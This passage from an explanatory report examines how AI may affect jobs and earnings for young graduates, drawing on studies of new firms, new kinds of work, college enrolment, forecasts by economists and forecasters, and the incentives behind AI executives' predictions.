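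Two studies try to isolate the effect of AI on new firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024 to compare small areas that had many people with AI skills before ChatGPT with areas that had few. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose in the areas with many. The increase equalled 6.0% of all new firms in China and was strongest among first-time entrepreneurs. But it consisted entirely of small firms, with less capital and smaller founding teams than before, and the number of new large firms fell. Areas with many AI specialists may also have gained firms for other reasons, such as investors' enthusiasm for AI-related businesses.

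*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that generative AI has made it easier for people to try new ideas on their own, while teams have used it to further improve the quality of their products. If that is right, AI lets more people enter the market without much improving their odds of reaching the top. Neither study suggests that the new firms will employ many graduates.

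### The age of successful founders

The founders of the fastest-growing American firms are usually middle-aged. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) linked government records on firms, workers and owners, and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new firms were 45 on average when they started. The result was similar in high-technology industries and in places known for start-ups. Founders who had previously worked in the same industry were much more successful.

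The study covers 2.7 million founders of firms that started between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one person, according to the website Silicon Canals. It therefore leaves out freelancers, and it predates generative AI. AI could well reduce the advantage of age, since a 23-year-old can now get passable help with contracts, bookkeeping and code that once required colleagues or savings. But that help draws mostly on knowledge that has been written down, and someone who has spent 20 years selling to hospitals also knows which departments have money and who has to sign. The Kenyan trial, in which AI advice helped only the owners who were already doing well, also suggests that AI may add to the value of experience.

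A typical successful founder of 45 has had two decades of jobs to learn an industry. If firms hire fewer beginners now, there may also be fewer founders in the 2040s.

### Kinds of work that did not exist in 1940

People who expect AI to create plenty of jobs often cite research by the economist David Autor. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

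The US Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles and adds a new one when enough people write it on their forms. It added "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. A new title does not always mean new work. The bureau added "Sommelier" in 2010, although people had been recommending wine for a living long before that.

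Nobody had counted the people with each job title, so Autor and colleagues estimated. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers had new jobs. This method assumes that a title invented last year has as many workers as one that is a century old, and its estimates turned out to be too high.

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) counted workers with new job titles directly, using what individuals had written on their census forms. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3% of workers had job titles introduced since 1970, while the old method would have given about one in three. The direct count may be a little low, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as existing work. If the old method exaggerated the 60% figure by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. But the exaggeration is probably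 worst for the newest titles, so the best guess seems to be between a third and 60%.

The new count also gives an idea of how fast new kinds of job spread. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had job titles introduced since 1930, or 3.6% of the workforce per decade. The later figure works out at 3.7%. At that pace, about one worker in 27 in 2035 would have a kind of job that did not exist in 2025. Autor and colleagues warn that such jobs do not build up evenly, so this is only a rough guide. AI may speed up the process, but Altman's well-paid jobs of 2035 would have to spread far faster than new work has in the past to matter to most graduates.

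Official recognition of new jobs is slower still. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census. "Airplane designer" entered the census index of occupations four decades later.

In both periods, people under 30 were the most likely to have new work and people aged 55 to 64 the least likely, even within the same occupation, industry and county. People with more education were also more likely to have it. People who had new work in 1940 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have it in 1950, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026). These findings are the best historical support for Altman's optimism about young people, though they apply much more to graduates than to those without degrees. Since 1980, new work for people who did not go to college has appeared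 largely in low-paid personal and health services.

New work also paid better, but by less than Altman's prediction of "super well-paid" jobs implies. People in new work earned about 17% more than others, mostly because new titles are common in occupations that already pay well. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earned 1.8% more, or nearly 4% more if the new work involved new technology. The premium was about 5% for titles added between 2000 and 2018, and it had disappeared for those added in the 1970s. Autor attributes the decline to other people learning the skill, so that it stops being scarce.

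AI may not create jobs in the same way. In an earlier paper, Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from inventions that do its tasks. The first kind led to new job titles and more employment, while the second reduced employment without leading to new titles. The second kind's effect seems to have grown stronger since 1980. In the payroll study, young workers' employment did worst in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, the kind of use that has not created new work before.

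The census index last changed in 2018, so it contains no jobs created by generative AI. Such jobs exist, including the "integrator" roles that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used to identify firms adopting the technology, but nobody has a comparable count of them or of how many accept beginners. Speaking to MIT about the new work to come, Autor said, "We don't know what it will be," and that we don't know who will be able to do it.

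### Comparing a 22-year-old with a 62-year-old

Altman worries more about a 62-year-old who does not want to retrain than about a new graduate. He is probably right when it comes to using AI tools. Gusto found that 71% of Generation Z founders who started a business in 2025 used AI to start it, compared with 42% of Baby Boomer founders. Both groups were enterprising enough to start a firm, so the age gap in the wider population could be quite different.

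In an earlier wave of automation, between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in one American city after another. Autor and colleagues note that the number of operators in those cities fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that women who had been operators were more likely than others to be in worse-paid work, or out of work, ten years later. But the next groups of young women, many of whom would once have become operators, were as likely to find jobs as before, because employers were hiring more secretaries and restaurant staff.

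So young women who had not yet become operators adapted more easily than those who had to leave the job. But young women in the 1930s had similar jobs to go to, and young people today may not. Office work is now the most exposed to AI, and Stanford's dashboard showed no growth over the past year in young people's employment in the least exposed occupations.

Starting work in a weak job market reduces earnings less than losing a job late in a career, at least in ordinary recessions. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who left university in good and bad economic years. When unemployment was five percentage points higher, graduates earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. In total, they lost a little under half a year's pay.

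*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied American men aged 50 or younger who lost an established job in a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, as it is now, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For older people, the danger is never working again. *Job Loss and Employment Patterns of Older Workers* (Chan and Stevens, 2001) found that people who lost a job at 55 were 20 percentage points less likely to be employed four years later than similar people who had kept theirs.

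These studies support Altman's view that each older worker affected loses more than each young one, but the number of people affected matters as much. Suppose 20 in every 100 graduates have a bad start that costs each of them half a year's pay, while two in every 100 older workers lose their jobs, which costs each of them 1.4 years' pay. The graduates lose ten years' pay in total and the older workers about three. The numbers of people are invented, but the pattern matches payroll records, which show weaker hiring of young people and rising employment among older workers.

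The Canadian graduates started at firms that paid badly and recovered by gradually moving to better ones. That may be harder in 2026, when few people are changing jobs and such moves are slower. Unlike a recession, AI could also reduce the demand for beginners permanently. For both reasons, ten years may be too optimistic an estimate for recovery.

### How students are changing course

Students are already moving away from computing, though economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Computing enrolment at American colleges fell by more than a tenth at every level in autumn 2026, while overall enrolment barely changed, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

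| Change from autumn 2025 | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

The figures are preliminary, and they understate how far new students have turned away from computing because they include people who chose it years ago. If four classes were usually equal in size and only the newest had shrunk, it would have to be about half its usual size to lower the total by 12.4%.

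AI is one likely reason. A researcher at the National Student Clearinghouse told the broadcaster KQED that AI had influenced the similar decline of autumn 2025, and also pointed to a fall in international students. Visa restrictions and cuts in federal research money hit graduate programmes especially hard that year. The Clearinghouse found in the same year's data that students were choosing more applied, data-focused and health-related programmes, not abandoning technical subjects altogether.

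Students who move from computing to health are responding sensibly to the payroll data, in which young home health aides have done much better than young programmers. Whether the move helps them depends on how many others do the same. Students who began a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, when hiring may be quite different. Those who stayed in computing could then face less competition.

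The change will also make later evidence harder to interpret. By 2030, employment of young programmers could fall simply because fewer people have trained for the job. Starting pay will then be a better guide, since it should rise if there are too few graduates and fall if employers no longer want them.

### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematics is a useful case because AI has advanced so far in it, and because young mathematicians resemble the able, flexible people whom Altman expects to do well. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. It found that 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

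The three organisers, themselves at MIT, call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and the answers might well be gloomier now.

In the written comments, one respondent feared that a university would rather spend $2,000 on AI use than $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher. Another worried that academic jobs would go to whoever could afford the most powerful models. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about how they pay for AI subscriptions, 62% said they use their own money. Altman told Stanford students that the playing field is most open at times of great change, but it is less open if beginners have to buy their own AI tools.

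Others described the training problem that Garicano and Rayo modelled. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do them easily, but the work gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent advised senior mathematicians to keep giving students such projects anyway.

The survey records only what respondents expect, and mathematicians who leave universities may do very well elsewhere. Some respondents were already considering AI safety research or more applied subjects. One respondent, however, found it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because the field would need more people to keep up with what AI produces.

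## What economists and professional forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to have only a modest effect on overall employment by 2030, even if the technology advances quickly. The outlook for new graduates is worse. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that covers them separately, forecasts that their unemployment rate will be 9.5% in 2030. Most other forecasts cover workers of all ages, so they are a poor guide to entry-level hiring.

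### Economists' forecasts if AI advances slowly or quickly

The most detailed survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete.

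The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was. To reach a level, AI had to work as cheaply and reliably as people do, but firms did not have to be using it.

| Scenario | Part of the description | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% |
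| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers | 14.0% |

Participants then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast, first with all possibilities taken into account and then assuming the rapid scenario.

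| Group | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Some of the decline is due to population ageing rather than AI. The median economist expects 61.5% in 2030 even if AI advances slowly. The difference between slow and rapid progress is 2.2 percentage points, or about six million people. For 2050 the difference is 4.2 points, which the researchers convert to roughly ten million lost jobs.

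People who lose a job and keep looking for another are still in the labour force, so the participation rate misses much of what Amodei warned about. The survey also asked what share of the labour force would be in each kind of work or unemployed. The median economist put unemployment at about 5% in 2030, or about 6% in the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal. Even the higher figure is below the unemployment rate in an ordinary recession.

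Economists most often explained their participation forecasts by citing job losses to AI, retraining and moves to other work, ageing, and past participation rates. They expected only modest economic growth from such a powerful technology, most often because they thought adoption would be slow. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and that shortages of energy and chips could hold AI back. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a similar view of AI as a "normal technology". He expects more checking and supervision around a smaller core of tasks, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That may protect employment in general, but beginners are badly placed to check work they have not yet learned to do.

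The economists' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of the probability covered participation rates from below 45% to almost 65%. The economists gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. The arrival of better AI will therefore not resolve the disagreement until people see how employers use it.

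Economists expected the share of the labour force in white-collar jobs to rise slightly, from 20.4% in 2025 to 21% in 2030, and to stay about the same in the rapid scenario. They were most confident that health and personal care jobs would grow, and they expected clerical jobs to decline. Their views on which occupations would grow were not clearly related to the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Either economists think exposure matters little for total employment, or they were thinking mainly about other influences, such as ageing.

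Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of especially well-known ones. The survey closed before most of the advances of 2026, including OpenAI's release of more than 700 solutions to open mathematical problems, so economists might now give rapid progress more than a 14% chance. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario should be less outdated, because those forecasts already assume AI that capable.

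### What economists agree on

Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* reports a poll from May 2026 by the business school's Clark Center, which regularly asks prominent economists whether they agree with short statements. The centre gives more weight to answers from people who are more confident. The results come from the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*

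| Effect of AI over the next ten years | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries | 9% | Almost two thirds | 25% |
| A negative impact on the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Substantially greater uncertainty about the likely returns to investment in education | 69% | Not given | Not given |

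The poll has no median forecast and no question about how the answers would change if AI advanced quickly. Its wording is also loose. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines a substantial effect as one that makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", so two economists who both expect unemployment to rise by one point could give opposite answers.

Still, the first two results show that these economists are much more willing to predict lower earnings for skilled workers than higher unemployment. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who was uncertain about the earnings statement, said that skilled workers who lose their jobs may adapt and take jobs from less skilled ones. Among the young, that would mean graduates taking work that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

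A poll by the job-search company Indeed found a similar concern about skilled workers over a much shorter period. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Labor Market Outlook Survey* has a panel of more than 100 economists and labour market analysts. In mid-2026, 52% of them expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the following year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. More of them expected downward pressure on wages for college-educated workers (57%) than for workers without a degree (34%). The question covered graduates of all ages, not just young ones.

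### Forecasts for new graduates

Metaculus publishes the main forecasts about young workers that specify an outcome and a date precisely enough to check. Anyone can take part, and the participants include five professional forecasters with strong records, who must explain their reasoning. The site combines all the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Participants do not bet money, but they earn scores and can win prizes.

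The figures below are from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 5 December 2026, so they reflect nearly all of the year's advances in AI. Each cell gives the median, then the range containing the middle half of the probability.

| Outcome | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment among new graduates | 7.9% (6.0 to 10.1) | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) |
| Underemployment among new graduates | 45% (42 to 49) | 48% (43 to 52) | 56% (47 to 64) |
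| Total US employment compared with 2025 | 0% (−2.3 to +1.8) | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
| Employment of software developers compared with 2025 | −1.4% (−6.5 to +2.5) | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) |

Forecasters expect little change in total employment but much worse job prospects for graduates. Metaculus's explanation is that AI can automate early-career tasks more easily than it can replace experience and judgement. This is essentially the argument that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge.

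The forecast of 7.9% for 2027 looks too high. The New York Fed put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, so the rate would have to rise 2.7 points in a little over a year. The St. Louis Fed found a rise of only two points between April 2023 and December 2025. Metaculus may be using a different definition of a new graduate, which would explain part of the gap, since it started from a rate of about 6%. Otherwise the forecast is hard to justify without a recession.

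Forecasters have become less pessimistic since the spring, even though AI has advanced a great deal. In the first round, Metaculus reported that they expected graduate unemployment of 12% in 2035 and a 3% fall in total employment. They also expected the three most vulnerable occupations to shrink by an average of 17.2%. They now expect an average fall of 9.6% in the three most vulnerable, which are software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives. The continued lack of mass layoffs may have reassured forecasters, or different people may have taken part. By December, only 54 people had forecast graduate unemployment for 2035.

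In an older Metaculus question, *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), 46 forecasters gave a 34% chance that this rate would reach 20% for three months before 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the newer forecast for 2030, which gives only a 25% chance of a rate above 11.7%. The newer forecast deserves more weight because it reflects an extra year of evidence.

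Metaculus also asks what would happen if AI stopped improving on standard tests. In that case, forecasters expect total employment in 2035 to be 0.7% higher than in 2025, instead of 2.2% lower. They therefore expect further progress in AI to lower employment by roughly three percentage points. They have not made the same comparison for graduates, so it is unclear how much of the graduate figures they attribute to AI.

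The professional forecasters disagree with one another too. Ľuboš Saloky expects total employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, including people who give up looking for work. Patrick Molgaard expects slower change. He notes that the number of people employed to develop and print photographs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although technology had already made the job more or less obsolete.

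### Goldman Sachs on displaced workers

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has produced some of the most widely quoted estimates. In October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June, he had put the 9% at about 15 million people over a decade.

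Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise labour productivity by 15%, then estimates job losses from what happened after earlier technologies raised productivity. In August 2025 it used the same assumption and estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers, within a range of 3% to 14%. The new figure is higher because Goldman now estimates that a given productivity gain displaces more workers. If AI raised productivity by 30% and this new relationship still held, it would displace up to 18% of workers, but a technology that advances that fast may not follow the historical pattern.

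Displacing 9% of workers would raise unemployment by much less than nine percentage points, because most people who lose a job find another. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Goldman, whose displacement estimate was then 6% to 7%, expected unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 points at the peak, or a million people. If 11 million people lost their jobs at an even pace over ten years, and each took a year to find work, about 1.1 million of them would be unemployed at any one time.

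But the losses may come unevenly. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions but fell sharply in recessions. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs during a two-year recession and took a year to find new ones, nearly four million would be out of work at once. That would add about two percentage points to the unemployment rate, on top of the recession's other effects.

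Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027. In its November 2026 outlook, it expects little hiring and few layoffs for another year, with AI displacement having a larger effect after that. If so, the class of 2027 would look for their first jobs while firms were hiring little, and could then face layoffs with only a year or two of experience.

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (April 2026) estimates that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The bank's economists combined a score for how easily AI can replace workers with an index, by economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI can help them. They estimated that AI had added about 9,000 jobs a month in occupations where it mainly helps people, which implies that it had cut about 25,000 a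 month in the others. The losses appeared to fall largely on younger, less experienced workers.

By June the estimate of the net loss was about 11,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Displacing 15 million people in ten years would mean an average of 125,000 a month, five times the gross loss that Goldman estimated in April. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, but displacement would clearly have to speed up a lot for Goldman's long-term forecast to come true.

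Goldman has made few numerical forecasts for young workers. In August 2025, its economist Briggs warned that young technology workers were most at risk, according to *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first* (Rogelberg, 2025). In its December 2026 update, Goldman found that unemployment among young technology workers had edged up and was higher than among technology workers overall.

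The consultancy McKinsey projects that between 6 million and 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035, Lichtenberg reports. The midpoint is about 7% of current employees, close to Goldman's earlier figure, but the two estimates measure different things, since people can change occupation without ever being out of work.

### Official projections

The US government's projections are the most optimistic about employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, show total employment growing by 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade.

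| Occupational group | Projected change, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +13.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +8.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

The projected growth in computing could come entirely from experienced staff, so it can be consistent with the payroll data on young programmers. The group also includes data scientists, whose numbers the bureau expects to grow by 34.6%. The projected loss of about 752,000 office support jobs is more worrying for people without degrees, because many of those jobs require little training.

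These numbers are much weaker evidence about AI's effects than they appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics extends historical relationships into the future, assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a change. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes the results as projections, not forecasts. Although the August release came out after many of the year's advances, this method would hardly reflect them.

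Metaculus uses the bureau's projections as a rough picture of a future with little or no effect from AI. That is questionable, because its own forecasters expect total employment to grow only 0.7% by 2035 if AI stops improving. The bureau's projection and the main Metaculus forecast for total employment differ by 5.7 percentage points, and further progress in AI accounts for only about half of that gap. The rest must come from other causes, such as the spread of existing AI or a more pessimistic view of the economy.

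Two other official measures rate occupations' exposure to AI but don't predict how many jobs will disappear. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, published a global index of exposure to generative AI in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own exposure categories with its latest projections, placing 206 occupations in the highest group, according to TechInformed.

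### When AI might do entire jobs

Some people who follow AI closely expect much faster change than most economists do. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had previously expected a longer wait, gave his reasons for predicting superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he also argues that current models cannot yet automate all white-collar work because they lack basic learning abilities. A new employee may be less capable than AI on the first day but, unlike current models, will know the firm's customers and habits after six months. If AI learns to do the same, junior workers will lose one of their main advantages.

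Later that month Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil gave a chance of around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

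Even Erdil's later date falls early in the career of today's graduates, since someone who graduates at 22 in 2026 will be 36 in 2040. Full automation presumably means that AI can do every job, and AI could do most junior office work long before that. But these are personal judgements about technology, and neither man gave an employment figure. That omission matters a lot, because the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected most people to keep working even if AI outperformed humans at most tasks by 2030.

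### Comparison with Altman and Amodei

| Source | Date of forecast | Who it covers | Horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar workers | Within one to five years | AI could eliminate half of the jobs |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Everyone | Within one to five years | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% |
| Altman | August 2025 | Graduates | 2035 | New and very well-paid jobs could appear |
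| Altman | May 2026 | Everyone | None | No "jobs apocalypse" |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Everyone | 2030 | Unemployment of about 5%, or 6% if AI advances rapidly |
| Clark Center | May 2026 | Everyone in advanced countries | 2036 | 9% expect a substantial rise in unemployment, 25% do not |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Mid-2026 | College-educated workers | Mid-2027 | 57% expect downward pressure on wages |
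| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | Everyone | 2035 | Employment up 3.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | Everyone | About a decade | Up to 9% of workers displaced |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Everyone | 2035 | Employment down 2.2% |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | New graduates | 2030 | Unemployment of 9.5% |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | New graduates | 2035 | Unemployment of 10.5% |

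The clearest conflict is over Amodei's unemployment figure. He and the economists considered the same measure, the same population and nearly the same date, but his lowest number is well above theirs for rapid progress. Metaculus forecasters consider his lower figure more plausible than the economists do, as an unlikely but serious possibility. They see a one-in-four chance that total employment in 2030 will be at least 6.2% lower than in 2025. A 6.2% fall would put unemployment at about 10% if the labour force stayed the same size. Amodei may also have moved closer to the economists, since he has more recently argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%.

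His warning about entry-level jobs is harder to compare with the economists' predictions, because they did not forecast those jobs. They predicted a steady white-collar share, which does not contradict his warning. If beginners hold a tenth of white-collar jobs, losing half of the beginners' jobs would lower the white-collar share from about 20% of the labour force to 19%.

The Metaculus forecasts for graduates are a better test. About 43% of employed recent graduates are now underemployed, meaning they have jobs that don't typically require a degree. Suppose only half of the other graduates' jobs are entry-level and AI eliminates half of those. If the graduates affected all took jobs that don't require a degree, underemployment would rise to about 57%. The median forecast for 2030 is 48%, so forecasters expect a clear rise in underemployment, but considerably less damage than Amodei warned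 of.

Goldman's 9% counts everyone whom AI displaces over about ten years, including those who quickly find other work, so it does not support Amodei's figure of 10% to 20% unemployment. Goldman's estimate and the Metaculus forecasts for total employment are both compatible with Altman's view that there will be no jobs apocalypse. Even 10.5% unemployment among new graduates would hardly affect the national rate.

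Altman's optimism about the young conflicts with the graduate forecasts, at least for graduates as a group. He expects exciting new jobs in 2035, when Metaculus forecasters expect most employed new graduates to have jobs that do not require a degree. Both could be right about different people. The same forecasters expect the number of software developers to fall by 10.4% between 2025 and 2035 and their median hourly wage to rise by 9.7%, presumably after inflation, so a graduate who gets one of the remaining jobs could do very well.

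## How to weigh forecasts from people with a stake in AI

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run companies whose value depends on what people believe about AI. Their forecasts about jobs may still be right, but they are weaker evidence than the same forecasts from someone with no financial stake in AI. Readers can weigh such a forecast by asking how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false, and how similar forecasts have turned out.

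### Why both optimism and alarm can help an AI company

Altman's optimism is commercially useful to OpenAI. People who expect AI to make them more capable are more likely to pay for it, and voters who aren't worried about their children's jobs are less likely to demand taxes or restrictions on it. Investors also prefer products that the public doesn't dislike. When Altman played down the danger to jobs in May 2026, OpenAI was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion, according to Claims Journal.

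Alarming forecasts can be just as useful to AI companies as optimistic ones. A warning that AI could do half of all entry-level office work is also a claim about how good the product is, and employers who believe it may buy sooner for fear of falling behind. Olson (2026) writes in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Warnings can also encourage regulation that a large company can afford to comply with more easily than a start-up, although strict rules would hurt the large company too.

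Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reports that several executives became more optimistic just as public hostility to AI was growing and OpenAI and Anthropic were rumoured to be going public. The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence that self-interest changed their forecasts, because by then they had also seen another year pass without mass layoffs, which is a good reason to become more optimistic.

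Investors and employers also have a stake in AI. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told Axios that he doesn't believe the "doom and gloom" about jobs. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI this year. Layoffs can offset the cost of AI, says Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Layoffs made to pay for AI don't show that AI can do the jobs that were cut.

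Forecasts from powerful people can also help bring about what they predict. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that technology executives who predict that AI will be everywhere are trying to get people to act accordingly. If enough employers decide that juniors are obsolete and stop hiring them, juniors will struggle to find work even if the software disappoints.

### What executives know that outsiders do not

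The best reason to take executives' forecasts seriously, despite their stake, is that they see new models months before the public and see how customers use them. This knowledge deserves real weight on questions about the technology, where outsiders have often been too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about future events. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

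But a lead of a few months helps much more in predicting next year's models than the job market of 2035. Hiring also depends on customers, managers and laws, and the head of an AI company has no special knowledge of these. This fits well with Altman's own assessment that he was roughly right about the technology and pretty wrong about its social effects.

Insiders as a group also don't seem to know anything that leads to Amodei's conclusion. The AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who included employees of AI companies, gave almost the same median forecast for labour force participation in 2030 as the economists did. This is only modest evidence against the executives' forecasts, because few of the specialists are likely to have seen the strongest unreleased models.

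### Research by AI companies' own economists

AI companies also produce some of the research on jobs, and much of the rest uses their data. Even the Stanford payroll study relies on exposure scores from a team mostly at OpenAI and usage data from Anthropic.

| Research | Link to an AI company | Main result | Does the result suit the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI staff | AI could speed up many office tasks | Yes, it makes the product look capable |
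| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Both work for Google | Hiring weakened before ChatGPT | Yes, it shifts blame away from AI |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Both work for Anthropic | Unemployment flat, but fewer young people starting exposed jobs | Partly |
| Shen and Tamkin | Tamkin works for Anthropic | Programmers learned less with AI | No |
| Raymond and Dillon | One works for Microsoft | Copilot reduced junior hiring | No |

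Two of the five results clearly go against the company's interest, so it would be wrong to dismiss this research as marketing. A researcher's employer is a reason to check the work. Outsiders can check most of it, but they can't tell whether a company has held back studies with worse results.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has publicly disagreed with his chief executive's account. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Nor had unemployment risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. But he acknowledged that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. A company facing public hostility would welcome the unemployment finding, so his acknowledgement about young workers is probably more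 informative.

### How far an interested statement should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks an optimistic claim about young workers is as likely to be true as false. An executive would make the claim in 90 of 100 cases where it is true and in 70 of 100 cases where it is false, because it helps the company either way. The claim is then true in 90 of the 160 cases in which the executive makes it, so hearing it should raise the listener's belief only from 50% to about 56%.

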